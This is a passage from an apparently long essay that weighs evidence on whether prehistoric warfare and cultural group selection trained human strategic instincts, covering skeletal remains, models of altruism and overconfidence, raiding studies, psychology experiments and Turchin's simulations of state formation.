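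Of the 61 people, 38 had injuries, and 25 had marks left by projectiles such as arrows or spears. Injuries were about equally common in men and women, and one of the victims was about four years old. Ten people had both healed and unhealed injuries, so they had probably survived one attack before suffering another.

A single massacre would leave an unusual number of older children and teenagers in a cemetery, because people of that age seldom die of other causes. Jebel Sahaba has no such excess, and some later burials had disturbed earlier ones. Projectiles had hit people from behind as often as from the front, which would be unexpected in a face-to-face battle. Crevecoeur and colleagues conclude that the community suffered repeated raids or ambushes, perhaps as a changing climate forced neighbouring groups to compete for land.

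The proportion who died violently depends on what counts as evidence. Of the skeletons, 26% have unhealed wounds. Including those with stone points lying where flesh used to be raises the figure to 54%, and including people buried with a victim raises it to about 64%. Bowles used 46%, from the older research. Replacing that with 26% would lower the plain average of his archaeological figures only from about 14% to 12%, so his general estimate does not depend on this cemetery.

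Healed wounds are relevant to training because they show that some injured people survived and could pass on what they had learned. Someone who had lived through an ambush, for example, could teach their children to watch the path where it happened.

The evidence from Nataruk, near Lake Turkana in Kenya, is harder to interpret. At least 27 people died there about 10,000 years ago. *Inter-group violence among early Holocene hunter-gatherers of West Turkana, Kenya* (2016) reports that ten of the 12 skeletons whose bones were still joined had signs of a violent death. Attackers seem to have killed a group of hunter-gatherers at the edge of a lagoon.

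Stojanowski, Seidel and colleagues (2016), in *Contesting the massacre at Nataruk*, questioned whether there had been a massacre. ASU News' *ASU team digs into archaeological argument* (2016) explains their reasons. A blow to the head usually produces cracks that spread out from the point of impact, but the cracks in the Nataruk skulls formed grids or crossed the strongest parts of the bone, as they might if soil had crushed the skulls after death. The bodies lying face down also seemed to date from an earlier time than those lying on their sides, which suggested a cemetery where burial customs had changed.

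The original researchers, Mirazón Lahr, Rivera and colleagues, disagree on both points in *Reply to Stojanowski et al*. They describe one skull with two separate points of impact, each with radiating cracks, and say they know of no way soil could have caused this. They also deny that position was related to age, and say the remains lay scattered over 20,000 square metres with no sign of burial pits.

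The critics may be right about some of the skulls, but soil pressure cannot explain the projectiles embedded in the bones. At least some of these people probably died in an attack. But we can learn little from a single massacre about how often such attacks happened, and nothing about whether the attackers won because they planned well or because they outnumbered their victims.

Evidence of violence is more plentiful after farming began. *Large-scale violence in Late Neolithic Western Europe* describes a rock shelter in northern Spain with the remains of at least 338 people, where about 45% of the adolescent and adult males had injuries. Where the sex was clear, most of the unhealed wounds were on men, so many of these men may have died as fighters. At Jebel Sahaba, by contrast, both sexes were about equally likely to be wounded. Farming communities like the one in Spain may have given men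 more practice in fighting, but they existed for only a few hundred generations.

### How deadly war could affect evolution

Bowles investigated whether war could have helped altruism spread. Altruists help their group even when it puts them at a disadvantage, for example by risking their lives to defend it. Within a group, they should have fewer children than people who leave the fighting to others. But groups with many altruists may win more wars and take over the land of groups with few.

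In the model, each group has a probability k in each generation of fighting another group to the finish. The loser disappears, and the winner doubles in size and splits into two. The highest cost of altruism, c*, at which the trait can still spread is

c* = 2kλ_A [F/(1 − F) + 1/n]

Here λ_A measures how much a group's chance of winning increases as its proportion of altruists rises. F is the share of genetic variation that lies between groups, and n is the number of people in one generation of a group. Altruism can survive a greater disadvantage to the altruist if wars are frequent, if altruists help to win them, or if groups differ a lot genetically. The 1/n term accounts for the small benefit an altruist also gets from the group's success.

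Real fights rarely eliminate a whole group, so Bowles converts war deaths into an equivalent number of fights in which the losing group is wiped out. A group loses half of its fights on average, so k, the rate of such fights per generation, is twice the share of deaths due to war. His average share of 14% gives k = 0.28, or about one such fight every 90 years.

For the Murngin, k is about 0.41. With F = 0.04, n = 26 and λ_A = 2, the formula gives c* = 0.133, so altruism could spread even if it reduced an altruist's expected number of offspring by about 13% of the average. For the more peaceful Anbara, c* is about 0.03. Even a 3% loss is substantial, because without competition between groups it would reduce the proportion of altruists from 90% to 10% in only 150 generations.

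The model's weak point is λ_A, which sets how much a larger share of altruists improves a group's chance of winning. Bowles says that there is no way to estimate it for hunter-gatherers, so he chooses plausible values. When it is 2, a group with ten percentage points more altruists than its opponent wins 60% of the time. The rejoinder depends on whether the quality of a group's members affects the result of a war, and the model assumes that it does. The model shows that war may have been deadly enough for evolution to favour a trait that helped groups to win, but it does not show that any particular trait did help. Bowles also cautions that war may not be what made humans altruistic.

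More importantly for the rejoinder, altruism is different from strategic skill. Later models have a similar focus. *Why war is a man's game* models the evolution of men's and women's willingness to join a war party, and *The demography of human warfare can drive sex differences in altruism* models the evolution of altruism. Such models explain why people might fight bravely for their group, but they explain little about why people might outwit another group.

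Planning ability would probably evolve differently. It may help its owner hunt or win arguments, in which case it could spread without war. A group may also need only one or two good planners, whereas every additional brave fighter is useful. If so, λ_A for planning would be large while planners were rare and then fall almost to zero, and war would do little to make the ability common.

Bowles adds that the model applies even more strongly to customs than to genes, because neighbouring groups differ more in their customs than in their genes. This would be a form of cultural group selection, in which customs and institutions spread because groups that have them defeat or absorb other groups, or are copied by them. A rule about posting guards could spread this way even if its followers were not born more cautious than other people.

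### Whether warriors had more children

Selection can also act on individuals within a group if successful warriors have more children than other men. Napoleon Chagnon's *Life histories, blood revenge, and warfare in a tribal population* (1988) drew on 23 years of research among the Yanomamö of the Amazon. Of the men aged about 25 or older, 44% had taken part in killing someone, and violence caused about 30% of deaths among adult men. Chagnon's best-known result, summarised by the anthropologist Stephen Beckerman in Penn State's *Warriors do not always get the girl*, was that killers had significantly more wives and children than other men.

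This kind of comparison has several problems. Older men have had more time both to kill and to have children, so the two can be correlated even if neither causes the other. A headman may have several wives because of his position and may also be more likely to join raids. A survey of living men also leaves out those who died raiding.

Surveying only survivors can by itself reverse a result. In a hypothetical group of 100 raiders, 30 die before having any children and the other 70 have four each, while 100 other men have three each. A survey of survivors would find that raiders had more children, by four to three, but the average for all 100 raiders is only 2.8.

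Beckerman and colleagues studied the Waorani of Ecuador, who may have had the highest homicide rate of any society known to anthropologists. According to Singing to the Plants (2009), a blog about the Amazon, they designed their research to avoid the main objections to Chagnon's methods. For *Life histories, blood revenge, and reproductive success among the Waorani of Ecuador*, they interviewed 121 elders and obtained the complete raiding histories of 95 warriors, which let them compare men over their whole raiding careers.

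They found that the more aggressive warriors had less reproductive success than the milder ones. School for Advanced Research's *Waorani Warfare*, by the organisers of a later meeting on the project, reports more cautiously that men who took part in more lethal raids had no fitness advantage. Both versions contradict the idea that violence generally benefits those who use it, but they cannot show that fighting had no benefits at all, because they compare only more and less aggressive warriors. In such a violent society, a man who never fought might have done worse than either.

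In *Warfare and reproductive success in a tribal population*, Glowacki and Wrangham studied small livestock raids among the Nyangatom, East African herders whose men need many animals to marry. Science Codex's *Aggressive men and reproduction* reports that men who took part in raids had more wives, and so more opportunity to have children. This correlation could arise partly because men from wealthier or better-connected families found it easier both to raid and to marry.

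Differences in what raiders gain could explain the contrast with the Waorani. A stolen cow can help pay for a marriage, while a killing invites revenge. Beckerman and colleagues suspect that the time between revenge raids may help explain why the Waorani and Yanomamö differed.

Customs also affect the rewards of fighting. Glowacki and Wrangham (2013), in *The Role of Rewards in Motivating Participation in Simple Warfare*, compared small-scale societies and found that a higher proportion of people died in conflict where warriors could gain more kinds of benefit. This may be because rewards encourage men to fight, or because societies with a lot of war have to reward their fighters. Since customs can change within a few generations, selection may have favoured aggressive men only temporarily.

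None of these comparisons shows that the tendency to raid is inherited. A man who goes on a raid because someone killed his brother may have the same genes for aggression as a neighbour whose brother is alive.

### Planning a raid

*When cooperation begets cooperation* describes the most common form of small-scale warfare as a surprise raid by warriors who hope to injure or kill at least one member of another group. Battles between large armies are therefore a poor guide to this kind of fighting. Men join raids voluntarily and often drop out before the raid begins. Successful raiders may gain status or valuables, but their whole group benefits if its neighbours become more reluctant to attack or if it gains access to their land.

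Even a small raid involves many decisions. The organiser has to choose a target, guess when its defenders will be off guard and judge how many men are enough. He has to recruit them without the victims learning of the plan, though the victims may have relatives in his camp. During the raid, someone must decide when to attack and when to run. Afterwards the group may have to move, find allies or offer peace before the victims' relatives take revenge.

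Several of these decisions call for planning and deception, but most of the men on a raid do not have to make them. A follower may need little more than strength, courage and loyalty. The feedback is also misleading, which is a small-scale case of the credit assignment problem. A raid that kills its target and returns safely looks like a success that evening, but the revenge may come years later and fall on the raider's brother.

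Some men also had far more experience of raiding than others. Of 137 Yanomamö men who had taken part in killings, 60% had been involved in only one, a few in more than ten, and one man in 16. Among the Waorani, two men took part in or provoked the vast majority of the raids until other Waorani killed them in revenge. Most warriors therefore had very little practice, and the most experienced did not necessarily live to pass on what they had learned.

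The best evidence about strategy concerns alliances. For *Formation of raiding parties for intergroup violence* (2016), Glowacki, Isakov and colleagues followed Nyangatom raiding parties for three years and mapped the social connections among the men who might join them. Whether a raid began depended on the presence of particular leaders, who went on many raids, had more friends than other men and were more central in the network. Social skill, or at least popularity, helped to start raids. This finding does not show that popular leaders won more often, or that they had more children because of their skill.

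Yanomamö killers also seem to have used violence to make allies. Men who killed together often came from different communities, and those who had done so more often were more likely to live in the same place later. Killing together was also linked to exchanging marriage partners. A man who chose his companions well could therefore gain reliable in-laws and neighbours, a benefit that might favour alliance-building over many generations. But existing friendship or kinship could have led to both the joint killings and the marriages.

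Almost all the other data are about fighting, not strategy. Skeletons show who was wounded, and the studies of warriors' families compare men by how often they raided or killed. To find out whether selection favoured good planning, researchers would need to know who planned each raid, what he knew beforehand, how the raid compared with others against similar targets, and how many of his children survived. Counting raids is not enough, because the number a man joins reflects his strength, courage and loyalty as well as his judgement. A man with excellent judgement might have stayed at home for most raids, and researchers could not distinguish him from a coward in the records.

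## Experiments on strategic instincts in people today

The evidence on raids shows how often men fought but not how well they planned. Experiments on living people can test strategic ability more directly. If natural selection trained people for conflict, babies might have some strategic knowledge before they could have learned much, and adults might find a problem easier when it resembles one their ancestors faced. To explain much about how people handle war and business today, such abilities would also have to work on modern problems.

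### What babies expect from a conflict

Chimpanzees usually attack when they outnumber their victims, and lions, hyenas and some insects do much the same. Pun, Birch and Baron (2016), in *Infants use relative numerical group size to infer social dominance*, reported that babies as young as six months also take account of numbers, expecting a member of the larger group to get its way.

A baby can't say what it expects, so the researchers show it different endings to an animated story and measure how long it looks at each. A longer look suggests surprise. *Infants infer third-party social dominance relationships based on visual access* (Pun, Birch and Baron, 2022), a follow-up study, is the clearest example of this method. Babies aged 9 to 12 months saw two groups of three cartoon figures. One figure from each group tried to cross a platform at the same time, and the two got in each other's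 way. The rest of one group could see this, but a barrier blocked the other group's view. Then one of the two figures bowed and moved aside.

The babies looked for 13.6 seconds on average when the winner's allies could not see the conflict, and for 9.7 seconds when they could. Of the 48 babies, 36 looked longer when the allies could not see. In a second experiment, one group had three members and the other had two, but no allies could see the conflict, and the babies no longer expected the larger group to win. They seem to have understood that allies can't help in a fight they don't know about.

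Babies' ability to predict who will win a dispute does not have to be inborn. According to Spokes and Spelke (2017), in *Cradle of Social Knowledge*, babies use group size to make these predictions by six to nine months and body size by ten months. By 15 months, they also expect a character who has won a dispute over a place to win one over an object. Medical Xpress (2016) quotes the UBC researchers' suggestion that body size comes later because babies need more time to learn what it means. If babies can learn about body size in ten months, perhaps they can learn about group size in six. UBC Department of Psychology's *Friends matter* describes a possibly ancient capacity that babies are prepared to learn, which is a weaker claim than that they are born with it.

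Even if the expectation is inborn, human warfare need not have produced it. Our ancestors probably had reason to notice numbers long before they were human, and the babies know roughly what a chimpanzee on patrol needs to know.

### Cheaters and allies

Much of the debate about evolved social reasoning concerns a puzzle with four cards. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible sides show A, K, 4 and 7. People are asked which cards they must turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel has an even number on its back. The answer is A and 7, since only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule, but most people leave out the 7. They do much better if the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over 18, and the cards show beer, cola, 25 and 16. Most people then check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old.

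Leda Cosmides argued in *The Logic of Social Exchange* (1989) that people have an evolved ability to detect cheaters, meaning those who take a benefit without meeting its requirement. People's success at spotting violations of drinking laws could also come from familiarity with those laws, so she invented customs that nobody knew, such as one allowing only men with a tattoo to eat cassava root. People still did well. She also reversed the rule to say that if a man has a tattoo, he eats cassava root. Testing the reversed rule logically requires checking the tattooed man and the man not eating cassava. People tended instead to check the man without a tattoo and the man eating cassava, as they would if looking for cheaters.

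Dan Sperber, Francesco Cara and Vittorio Girotto replied in *Relevance Theory Explains the Selection Task* (1995) that people choose whichever cards the story makes relevant, and that a good story can bring the rule-breaking case to mind even if no one in it cheats. In one of their stories, a machine is supposed to print an E on the back of every card with a 6 on the front. It has been making mistakes, and the manager now says it is fixed. This leads readers to wonder about a 6 with the wrong letter behind it, and many more of them chose the right cards.

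Sperber and his colleagues showed that good performance on the cheating problems isn't enough to establish a special ability, but they did not rule one out. The reversed rule remains interesting, though a reader who has understood the custom might assume that the rule was badly worded. The failures matter as much to the evolutionary rejoinder as the successes, because if evolution did give people a cheater detector, it did not give them the general logic needed to solve the same puzzle with letters and numbers. The detector might help a diplomat notice that a treaty partner is taking the benefits without meeting its obligations, but not reason through a problem that doesn't look like cheating.

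Keeping track of allies seems to adapt more easily to new situations. Robert Kurzban, John Tooby and Leda Cosmides proposed in 2001 that people notice race mainly because it is a clue to who is allied with whom. Human ancestors travelled on foot and would rarely have met anyone of another race, so selection could hardly have favoured noticing race for its own sake. The researchers tested the idea with a memory task in which people see a series of faces, each with a remark, and must later say who said what. If people mix up two members of the same category more often than members of different ones, they have evidently been sorting the speakers by that category.

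*The correct way to test the hypothesis* recounts that researchers knew how to reduce racial stereotyping, but nobody had reduced people's tendency to sort others by race. Kurzban and colleagues reduced it by giving the speakers in their experiment alliances that cut across race. *Can race really be erased?*, a replication study, notes that Kurzban's team replicated its own result, while a later attempt by Johnson and Cesario found only a trend in the expected direction.

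A follow-up, *The Content of Our Cooperation, Not the Color of Our Skin*, removed even the visual signs of alliance. The speakers wore identical grey shirts, and only their remarks showed which of two charity groups they belonged to. Sorting by race fell by almost half when the speakers were men and disappeared when they were women. Charities did not exist when humans evolved, so people's ability to track alliances can work with new kinds of groups. It could presumably work with political parties or blocs of states too. But children spend years learning who is friends with whom, and the experiment can't show how much of the ability is innate.

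### Attack and defence

Carsten De Dreu and colleagues study conflict with games in which one side attacks and the other defends. *The nasty neighbor effect in humans* used a version of this game with players from 51 countries. Each player starts with 10 units of money, each worth a minute's average wage in that player's country. Both secretly decide how much to spend on the contest, and neither gets back what they spend. An attacker who spends more than the defender takes everything the defender has kept. Otherwise, both keep what they have left.

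If the attacker spends 5 and the defender 4, the attacker takes the defender's remaining 6 and ends with 11, while the defender ends with nothing. If the defender also spends 5, each ends with 5. Either way, the two together waste about half of the 20 units they started with.

Neither side can do well with a fixed plan. A defender who always spent 5 would make attacking unprofitable, because an attacker would have to spend 6 to gain 5. But if attacks stopped, the defender would do better to spend nothing, and an attacker could then take all 10 units by spending 1. As in the chimpanzees' matching games, both players have to be hard to predict.

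In a group version, *Environmental stress increases out-group aggression and intergroup conflict in humans* reports that people gave less to attack than to defence, and more to both than game theory predicts. When the attackers' environment was unpredictable, their average contribution to attack rose from 7.8 to 11.0, more than the change in their expected winnings would justify. One possible reason is that hardship makes people feel more solidarity with their own side.

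Fear also leads people to attack. In *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression*, Mifune, Simunovic and Yamagishi (2017) had 176 people play a game in which each player could strike first, at a small cost to the attacker and a larger one to the victim. People attacked out of fear of being struck, not spite, and they were no more likely to attack a member of another group than one of their own.

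People in these games seem cautious and easily alarmed, which fits an evolutionary past in which a successful attack could kill the victim. It also fits common sense, since a defender can lose everything. The overspending doesn't look like the result of good training. The games are poor evidence of skill in war because they are close to simulators. *Offensive unpredictability and defensive tracking in intergroup conflict show sex-differentiated patterns*, for example, describes a three-against-three contest with 24 rounds, 12 seconds per decision and a full reset after every round.

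### How many steps ahead people think

To outwit someone, it often helps to work out what they expect you to do. Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, measured how far people take this reasoning. Each person in a classroom group of 15 to 18 wrote down a number from 0 to 100. In some sessions, the prize of 20 German marks (about $13) went to whoever came closest to two-thirds of the group's average.

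Imagine a round with six players who choose 50, 40, 33, 25, 22 and 0. The average is 28.3, and two-thirds of that is 18.9, so 22 wins. The player who chose 33 may have assumed that the others would guess at random and average 50, and then taken two-thirds of 50. That is one step of reasoning. The winner may have expected everyone to think of 33, and so taken a second step. After n steps the choice is

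50 × (2/3)ⁿ

which gives 15 after three steps, 10 after four and eventually zero. Zero is the only Nash equilibrium, but in this round the player who followed the logic all the way to zero comes fourth.

Nobody in Nagel's two-thirds sessions chose zero in the first round, and the average was 36.7. Almost half of the choices were close to one or two steps of reasoning. In every version of the game, whatever the fraction, only 6% to 10% of choices were at three steps or more. The group played three more rounds, with each round's results on the blackboard, and the guesses fell. Even so, the most common choice stayed about two steps from the previous round's average. People seemed to be learning from the results rather than thinking further ahead.

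Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, turned this into a general theory. They suppose that players differ in how many steps they take, and that each one believes everybody else takes fewer. The share of players who take k steps is

f(k) = e^(−τ) τᵏ / k!

where τ is the average number of steps. Values of τ between 1 and 2 explained the results of nearly 100 games. If τ is 1.5, about 22% of players don't think strategically at all, 33% take one step, 25% take two and only 20% take more. A two-step player believes that everyone else takes no steps or one, in the ratio 1 to 1.5, so she expects an average of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40 and chooses 26.7.

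Reasoning only a few steps ahead can be good strategy. In Nagel's sessions, two-thirds of the average was about 24, so 22, the number two steps of reasoning leads to, was nearly the best choice. Someone who reasoned much further would have lost, unless they also knew how far other people reason. People who reason only a few steps can also do well as a group. In another game, players choose at the same time whether to enter a market that has room for only some of them, and about the right number enter even without practice. Camerer and his co-authors can explain this with a similar value of τ.

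The low number of reasoning steps people take is still a problem for the idea that competition between minds drove an arms race. Being one step ahead of a rival is always an advantage, so thousands of generations of outwitting one another might have produced people who easily take five or six steps, but apparently didn't. Either each extra step requires too much mental effort, or this kind of cleverness seldom determined who had more children.

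### When a false belief is useful

Selection might also have favoured habits of mind that look like mistakes. Johnson (2020), in *Strategic Instincts*, argues that some psychological biases evolved because they were useful and can still give leaders an advantage, although writers on politics usually blame such biases for disasters. Blumstein (2021), in *Leveraging evolved instincts*, a review of the book, compares them to a smoke detector that goes off when someone burns the toast. If a missed fire does 100 times as much harm as a false alarm, the detector should sound whenever the chance of fire is above 1 in 101, even though nearly all its alarms will be false.

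Overconfidence is harder to explain this way, because someone who overrates their own strength will get into fights they lose. Johnson and Fowler (2009), in *The Evolution of Overconfidence*, built a model to find out when it could pay. Two individuals each decide whether to claim something worth r. If only one claims it, that one gets it free. If both do, each pays a cost c and the stronger takes the prize. The expected payoff is

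E = p_W(r − c) − p_L c + p_O r

where p_W and p_L are the chances of winning and losing a fight, and p_O is the chance of getting the prize unopposed. Each individual misjudges the other's strength by an amount ε, too high as often as too low. Each also adds k to its own strength, so an overconfident individual has a positive k.

If you are slightly weaker than your rival and know it, you stay out and get nothing. If you wrongly believe you are stronger, you claim the prize, and there is some chance q that your rival overrates you and stays out. Your expected gain is qr − (1 − q)c, where r is the value of the prize and c is what you lose in a fight. The gain is positive when q is greater than c/(r + c). If the prize is worth twice what you would lose in a fight, the chance that your rival backs off has to be more than one in three.

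In Johnson and Fowler's model, the whole population becomes overconfident when the value of the contested resource (r) is more than 1.5 times the cost of conflict (c), with a bias (k) equal to the error in judging rivals (ε). When r is less than a third of c, the population can become underconfident. In between, overconfident and underconfident individuals can coexist, and accurate ones can survive only if errors about rivals are small. In a more realistic version, where the size of the errors varies, overconfidence prevails once r/c passes about 0.7, and accurate self-assessment is stable at only one exact ratio. In both versions, the less certain individuals are about their rivals, the larger the bias that selection favors. *Fortune Favours the Bold* (Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman, 2011) used a simulation to extend the argument to war.

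The model may explain why people are overconfident, but it doesn't show that they are good strategists. In the model, selection favors a false belief as long as the prizes are large enough, and the belief becomes a disadvantage when fighting does more harm. A leader with nuclear weapons risks losses far larger than almost any prize, so the model implies that such a leader should be underconfident. Johnson and Fowler suspect that the bias does harm in many modern settings. They also point out that it can spread by imitation and learning, so finding overconfident people doesn't show that the bias is genetic.

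### Overconfidence in war

Johnson's main historical case for overconfidence is George Washington, who kept fighting the British through setbacks that might have made a more realistic general give up. People also tend to explain others' actions by their motives rather than their circumstances, and Johnson argues that Neville Chamberlain would have done better to follow this tendency with Hitler at Munich. He also thinks hostility to the Japanese helped Americans work together in the Pacific war.

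Blumstein makes clear that each case has a counterexample. British leaders were overconfident too, and they lost. Readiness to see bad motives also caused mistakes in the Cuban Missile Crisis. Loyalty to their own side led the Japanese to prolong a war they were losing, and contempt for outsiders contributed to atrocities. Johnson acknowledges these harms and claims only that the biases help in the right conditions. But the right conditions are easy to identify once we know who won. Like a survey of surviving raiders, a book about Washington leaves out the forgotten rebels who were just as confident.

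An experiment avoids this problem by including the losers. In *Overconfidence in Wargames* (2006), Johnson, Rose McDermott and colleagues had people play leaders of rival countries in a simulated crisis. Players tended to overestimate how well they would do, and the more overconfident ones were more likely to attack. Men were more overconfident than women and attacked more. Testosterone was related to expectations of success across the whole group, but not among men or women separately, so the hormone may not have been the cause. *Contrary to popular belief, a testosterone boost doesn’t make men overconfident* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a more recent study that also counts against a simple hormonal explanation. A dose of testosterone did not make men rely more on gut instinct, and may have lowered their confidence in their own thinking.

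Professionals may be no better than players in a wargame, who have little experience of war. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) describes surveys of 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. The officials estimated the chance that various statements were true, such as that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Statements they gave a 90% chance were true 57% of the time, and statements they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. About 96% of the officials would have scored better if they had been less certain about everything. The officials were about as overconfident as 775 members of the public who took one of the same surveys online.

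These officials overrated their knowledge, whereas Johnson and Fowler's model is about overrating one's own strength, so the surveys don't test it. They do suggest that a career in national security doesn't correct people's intuitions very well, perhaps because officials seldom learn whether their judgements were right. With more time and a formal procedure, they can even be underconfident, as an earlier study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts found. Two minutes of training also made the surveyed officials significantly less overconfident, so if overconfidence is an instinct, people can apparently learn to correct for some of it quickly.

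### A video game without familiar cues

In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much people depend on what they already know. They made versions of a simple game that hid different kinds of visual information but otherwise played the same. Some versions took people much longer to finish, in one case more than twenty minutes instead of two. The most important knowledge was very general, such as that objects matter and that things that look alike behave alike.

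This helps explain why a person can play a new game at once while a program, which starts with something like the scrambled version, may need a great many attempts. But we can't tell from the experiment where the players' knowledge came from. Every player had spent years handling objects, and most had probably played other games, so hiding a cue kept them from using both inherited and learned knowledge. A player who no longer recognises a ladder, for example, can't use any knowledge of climbing she inherited or what she has learned from using ladders.

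Testing babies would help separate inherited skill from learned skill, but they can't play the game, and even a six-month-old has had six months of looking at things. Researchers separated the two in deer mice by swapping mothers, but nobody can raise a child without objects or other people to see how well the child plays.

### Are evolutionary explanations testable?

Critics of evolutionary psychology often complain that someone can invent an ancestral reason for almost any finding. For example, if people spend more on defence than on attack, a researcher can say that selection favoured caution, but could have said that it favoured boldness if they had spent more on attack. Because this kind of explanation can fit either result, it doesn't help us understand why people behaved as they did.

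The complaint that evolutionary explanations are invented after the fact is fair to some of this research but not all of it. The alliance hypothesis ruled out the result that would be expected if people noticed race simply because skin colour is easy to see, which is that information about who was cooperating with whom would make no difference. The information did make a difference for race but not for sex, which selection would plausibly have favoured noticing in its own right. It is hard to see how an explanation invented afterwards could have predicted that combination.

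Evolutionary predictions can also fail. People in economic games rarely show aggression towards outsiders, and some researchers suspected this was because the games lacked a cue that attacking would benefit the attacker's own group. *Null results for the steal-framing effect on out-group aggression* describes an experiment in which adding such a cue had no effect. Defenders of the theory could always say that another cue was missing, but each such excuse should make us less confident in the theory.

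More seriously, a successful prediction usually concerns what minds do now, and different histories could have produced the same mind. People might track alliances because their ancestors fought, because their ancestors shared food, or because every child needs friends at school. To support the claim that conflict trained us, researchers would have to find a skill that the other two explanations don't predict. Sutskever's comparison of old and new skills has the same limitation.

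## Recorded wars as trial and error

Genes probably hold only a small part of human strategic knowledge, so if past conflict trained people, they must have passed on most of the lessons through culture. People may have noticed what worked and told others, or cultural group selection may have preserved the customs of winning groups, even if nobody knew why those customs worked.

### How customs spread through conflict

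The environmental scientist Peter Richerson and the anthropologists Robert Boyd and Joseph Henrich developed much of the theory of cultural group selection. In *Cultural Evolution of Human Cooperation* (2003), they applied evolutionary ideas to the question of why people cooperate so much.

Suppose that every household in one village takes a turn on night watch, and that a neighbouring village posts no guards. People in the first village would rather sleep, but they shame anyone who misses a turn. Someone who marries into the village learns to keep watch too, so the two villages stay different even though people move between them. When raiders come, the village with guards loses fewer people. The other village may eventually scatter or start posting guards too. As the safer village grows, some of its families settle the empty land and keep a night watch there.

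Migration reduces genetic differences between neighbouring villages more than it reduces differences in custom. A newcomer passes on the genes she was born with, but she can adopt her new village's customs within weeks.

Nobody in the village has to know how many raids the guards prevented. Henrich stresses in *The Secret of Our Success* that people often benefit from customs they can't explain. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of food in the Australian interior, where local people ate nardoo, a fern that is harmful unless prepared properly. The explorers ate it without the full preparation, grew weaker and died. The local people had faithfully copied the procedure without having the chemistry to explain it.

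The speed of cultural group selection depends partly on how often groups disappear. In 1995, Soltis, Boyd and Richerson used anthropologists' accounts of warfare in New Guinea to estimate that about 2% to 31% of groups disappeared each generation. Most of the defeated people usually survived and moved in with relatives or allies. The researchers concluded that a custom that helped the group would take at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread.

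A simple calculation gives similar figures. Suppose that groups without a custom have a chance e of disappearing in each generation, that groups with it never disappear, and that the survivors take over the empty land in proportion to their numbers. The ratio of groups with the custom to groups without it then grows by a factor of 1/(1 − e) per generation. For the custom to spread from 10% of groups to 90%, that ratio has to grow 81-fold, so the number of generations is

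ln 81 / −ln(1 − e)

If e is 10%, the answer is 42 generations, or about 1,000 years. If e is 20%, it is 20 generations, or about 500 years. Both figures are optimistic, because real groups also disappear through famine and bad luck. At these speeds, only five to ten improvements could have spread one after another in the 5,000 years since the first large states, though several customs can spread at the same time.

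Imitation can be much faster because no group has to collapse first. Boyd and Richerson showed in a 2002 model that a useful custom can spread quickly if people copy neighbours who are visibly better off.

### War and the growth of states

Peter Turchin, a founder of cliodynamics (the mathematical modelling of history), thinks that war explains how people came to live in societies of millions. *War, space, and the evolution of Old World complex societies* (Turchin, 2013) describes a simulation that he and three colleagues built to test this, covering the farming regions of Africa, Europe and Asia from 1500 BCE to 1500 CE.

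The simulation divides the map into cells, each with one community. A community either has or lacks each of several "ultrasocial" customs, which help large numbers of people cooperate but are costly for those who follow them. An honest civil service might be an example. Left to themselves, communities drop these customs more readily than they adopt them. If a community adopts a missing custom with probability μ₀₁ per year and drops an existing one with probability μ₁₀, the share of communities with the custom settles at

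u = μ₀₁ / (μ₀₁ + μ₁₀)

If dropping a custom is 20 times as likely as adopting it, fewer than 5% of communities will have it.

War can raise that share. The strength P of a state is

P = 1 + βUS

where S is its number of communities, U is the average number of ultrasocial customs they have, and β sets how much the customs matter. Defenders on high ground get a bonus. An attack succeeds with probability

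(P_att − P_def) / (P_att + P_def)

and always fails if that number is negative. For example, take two states of ten communities on flat land, with β = 1. If the attacker averages four customs and the defender two, their strengths are 41 and 21, and the attack succeeds 32% of the time. An attack in the other direction cannot succeed.

The winner annexes the cell it attacked and may replace the losers' customs with its own, whether those are good or bad. Replacement is more likely if the winner has advanced military technology, which in the simulation starts along the edge of the Eurasian steppe and spreads outwards, reflecting the history of chariots and cavalry. Large states with few ultrasocial customs tend to break up.

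Turchin and his co-authors compared the model's results with historical maps of large states, then switched off parts of the model to see which mattered.

| Version of the simulation | Share of the real variation it explains |
|---|---|
| Full model | 65% |
| High ground gives no protection | 48% |
| Military technology starts in random places | 17% |
| Military technology doesn't help winners impose their customs | 16% |

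The simulation's good fit depends on where the technology starts and what it does. Its communities change at random, and nobody in it learns from a war. If history worked like this, war trained large populations to act together, much as natural selection trains a species, but a well-organised state could still have a poor strategist in charge.

Thomas (2014), in *If we have mis-communicated, should we call the whole thing off?*, objected that nothing in the model is specific to war. The "ultrasocial customs" could stand for any asset that makes a region powerful, and the "conquests" could stand for migrations or peaceful annexations. He suspected that the model would give the same results if the technology started in Egypt, Mesopotamia, the Indus valley and northern China, which were already complex societies in 1500 BCE. He also cited evidence that chariots first spread through the Near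 East as prestige objects and became important in war only later.

The modellers replied that ultrasocial customs differ from other assets because they disadvantage those who follow them, and that the model's accuracy "speaks for itself". As Thomas points out, accuracy alone is not enough, because a rival model might be equally accurate. A model that starts the technology in random places is a weak rival, since nobody thinks it happened that way. The modellers also told Thomas that elevation was not a strong predictor of where empires formed, but without elevation the model explains only 48% of the variation.

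In *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity* (2022), Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues compared 17 possible causes of social complexity, including irrigation, trade, class divisions, human sacrifice and belief in gods who punish wrongdoing. They used Seshat, a database of past societies, with data on 373 societies in 35 regions between 9600 BCE and 1900 CE. They tested the causes in more than 100,000 combinations, measuring how well conditions in one century predicted a society's size, its levels of hierarchy and the sophistication of its government in the next.

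Only farming and war had consistent effects, and the arrival of iron and cavalry had the strongest. The best formula for size was

Sₜ₊₁ = −0.24 + 1.2Sₜ − 0.04Sₜ² + 0.10A + 0.00002L + 0.16W + error

Here S is size on a scale where each extra point means a tenfold increase, and t is time in centuries. A is the farm yield in tons per hectare, L is the number of years since farming began, and W rises from 0 to 2 when iron and cavalry arrive. Under the formula, a region that yields one ton per hectare and has farmed for 3,000 years settles at an S of about 4.6 without iron and cavalry and about 6.0 with them, which makes the society more than 20 times as large. In each major part of Eurasia, empires of unprecedented size appeared three or four centuries after cavalry did.

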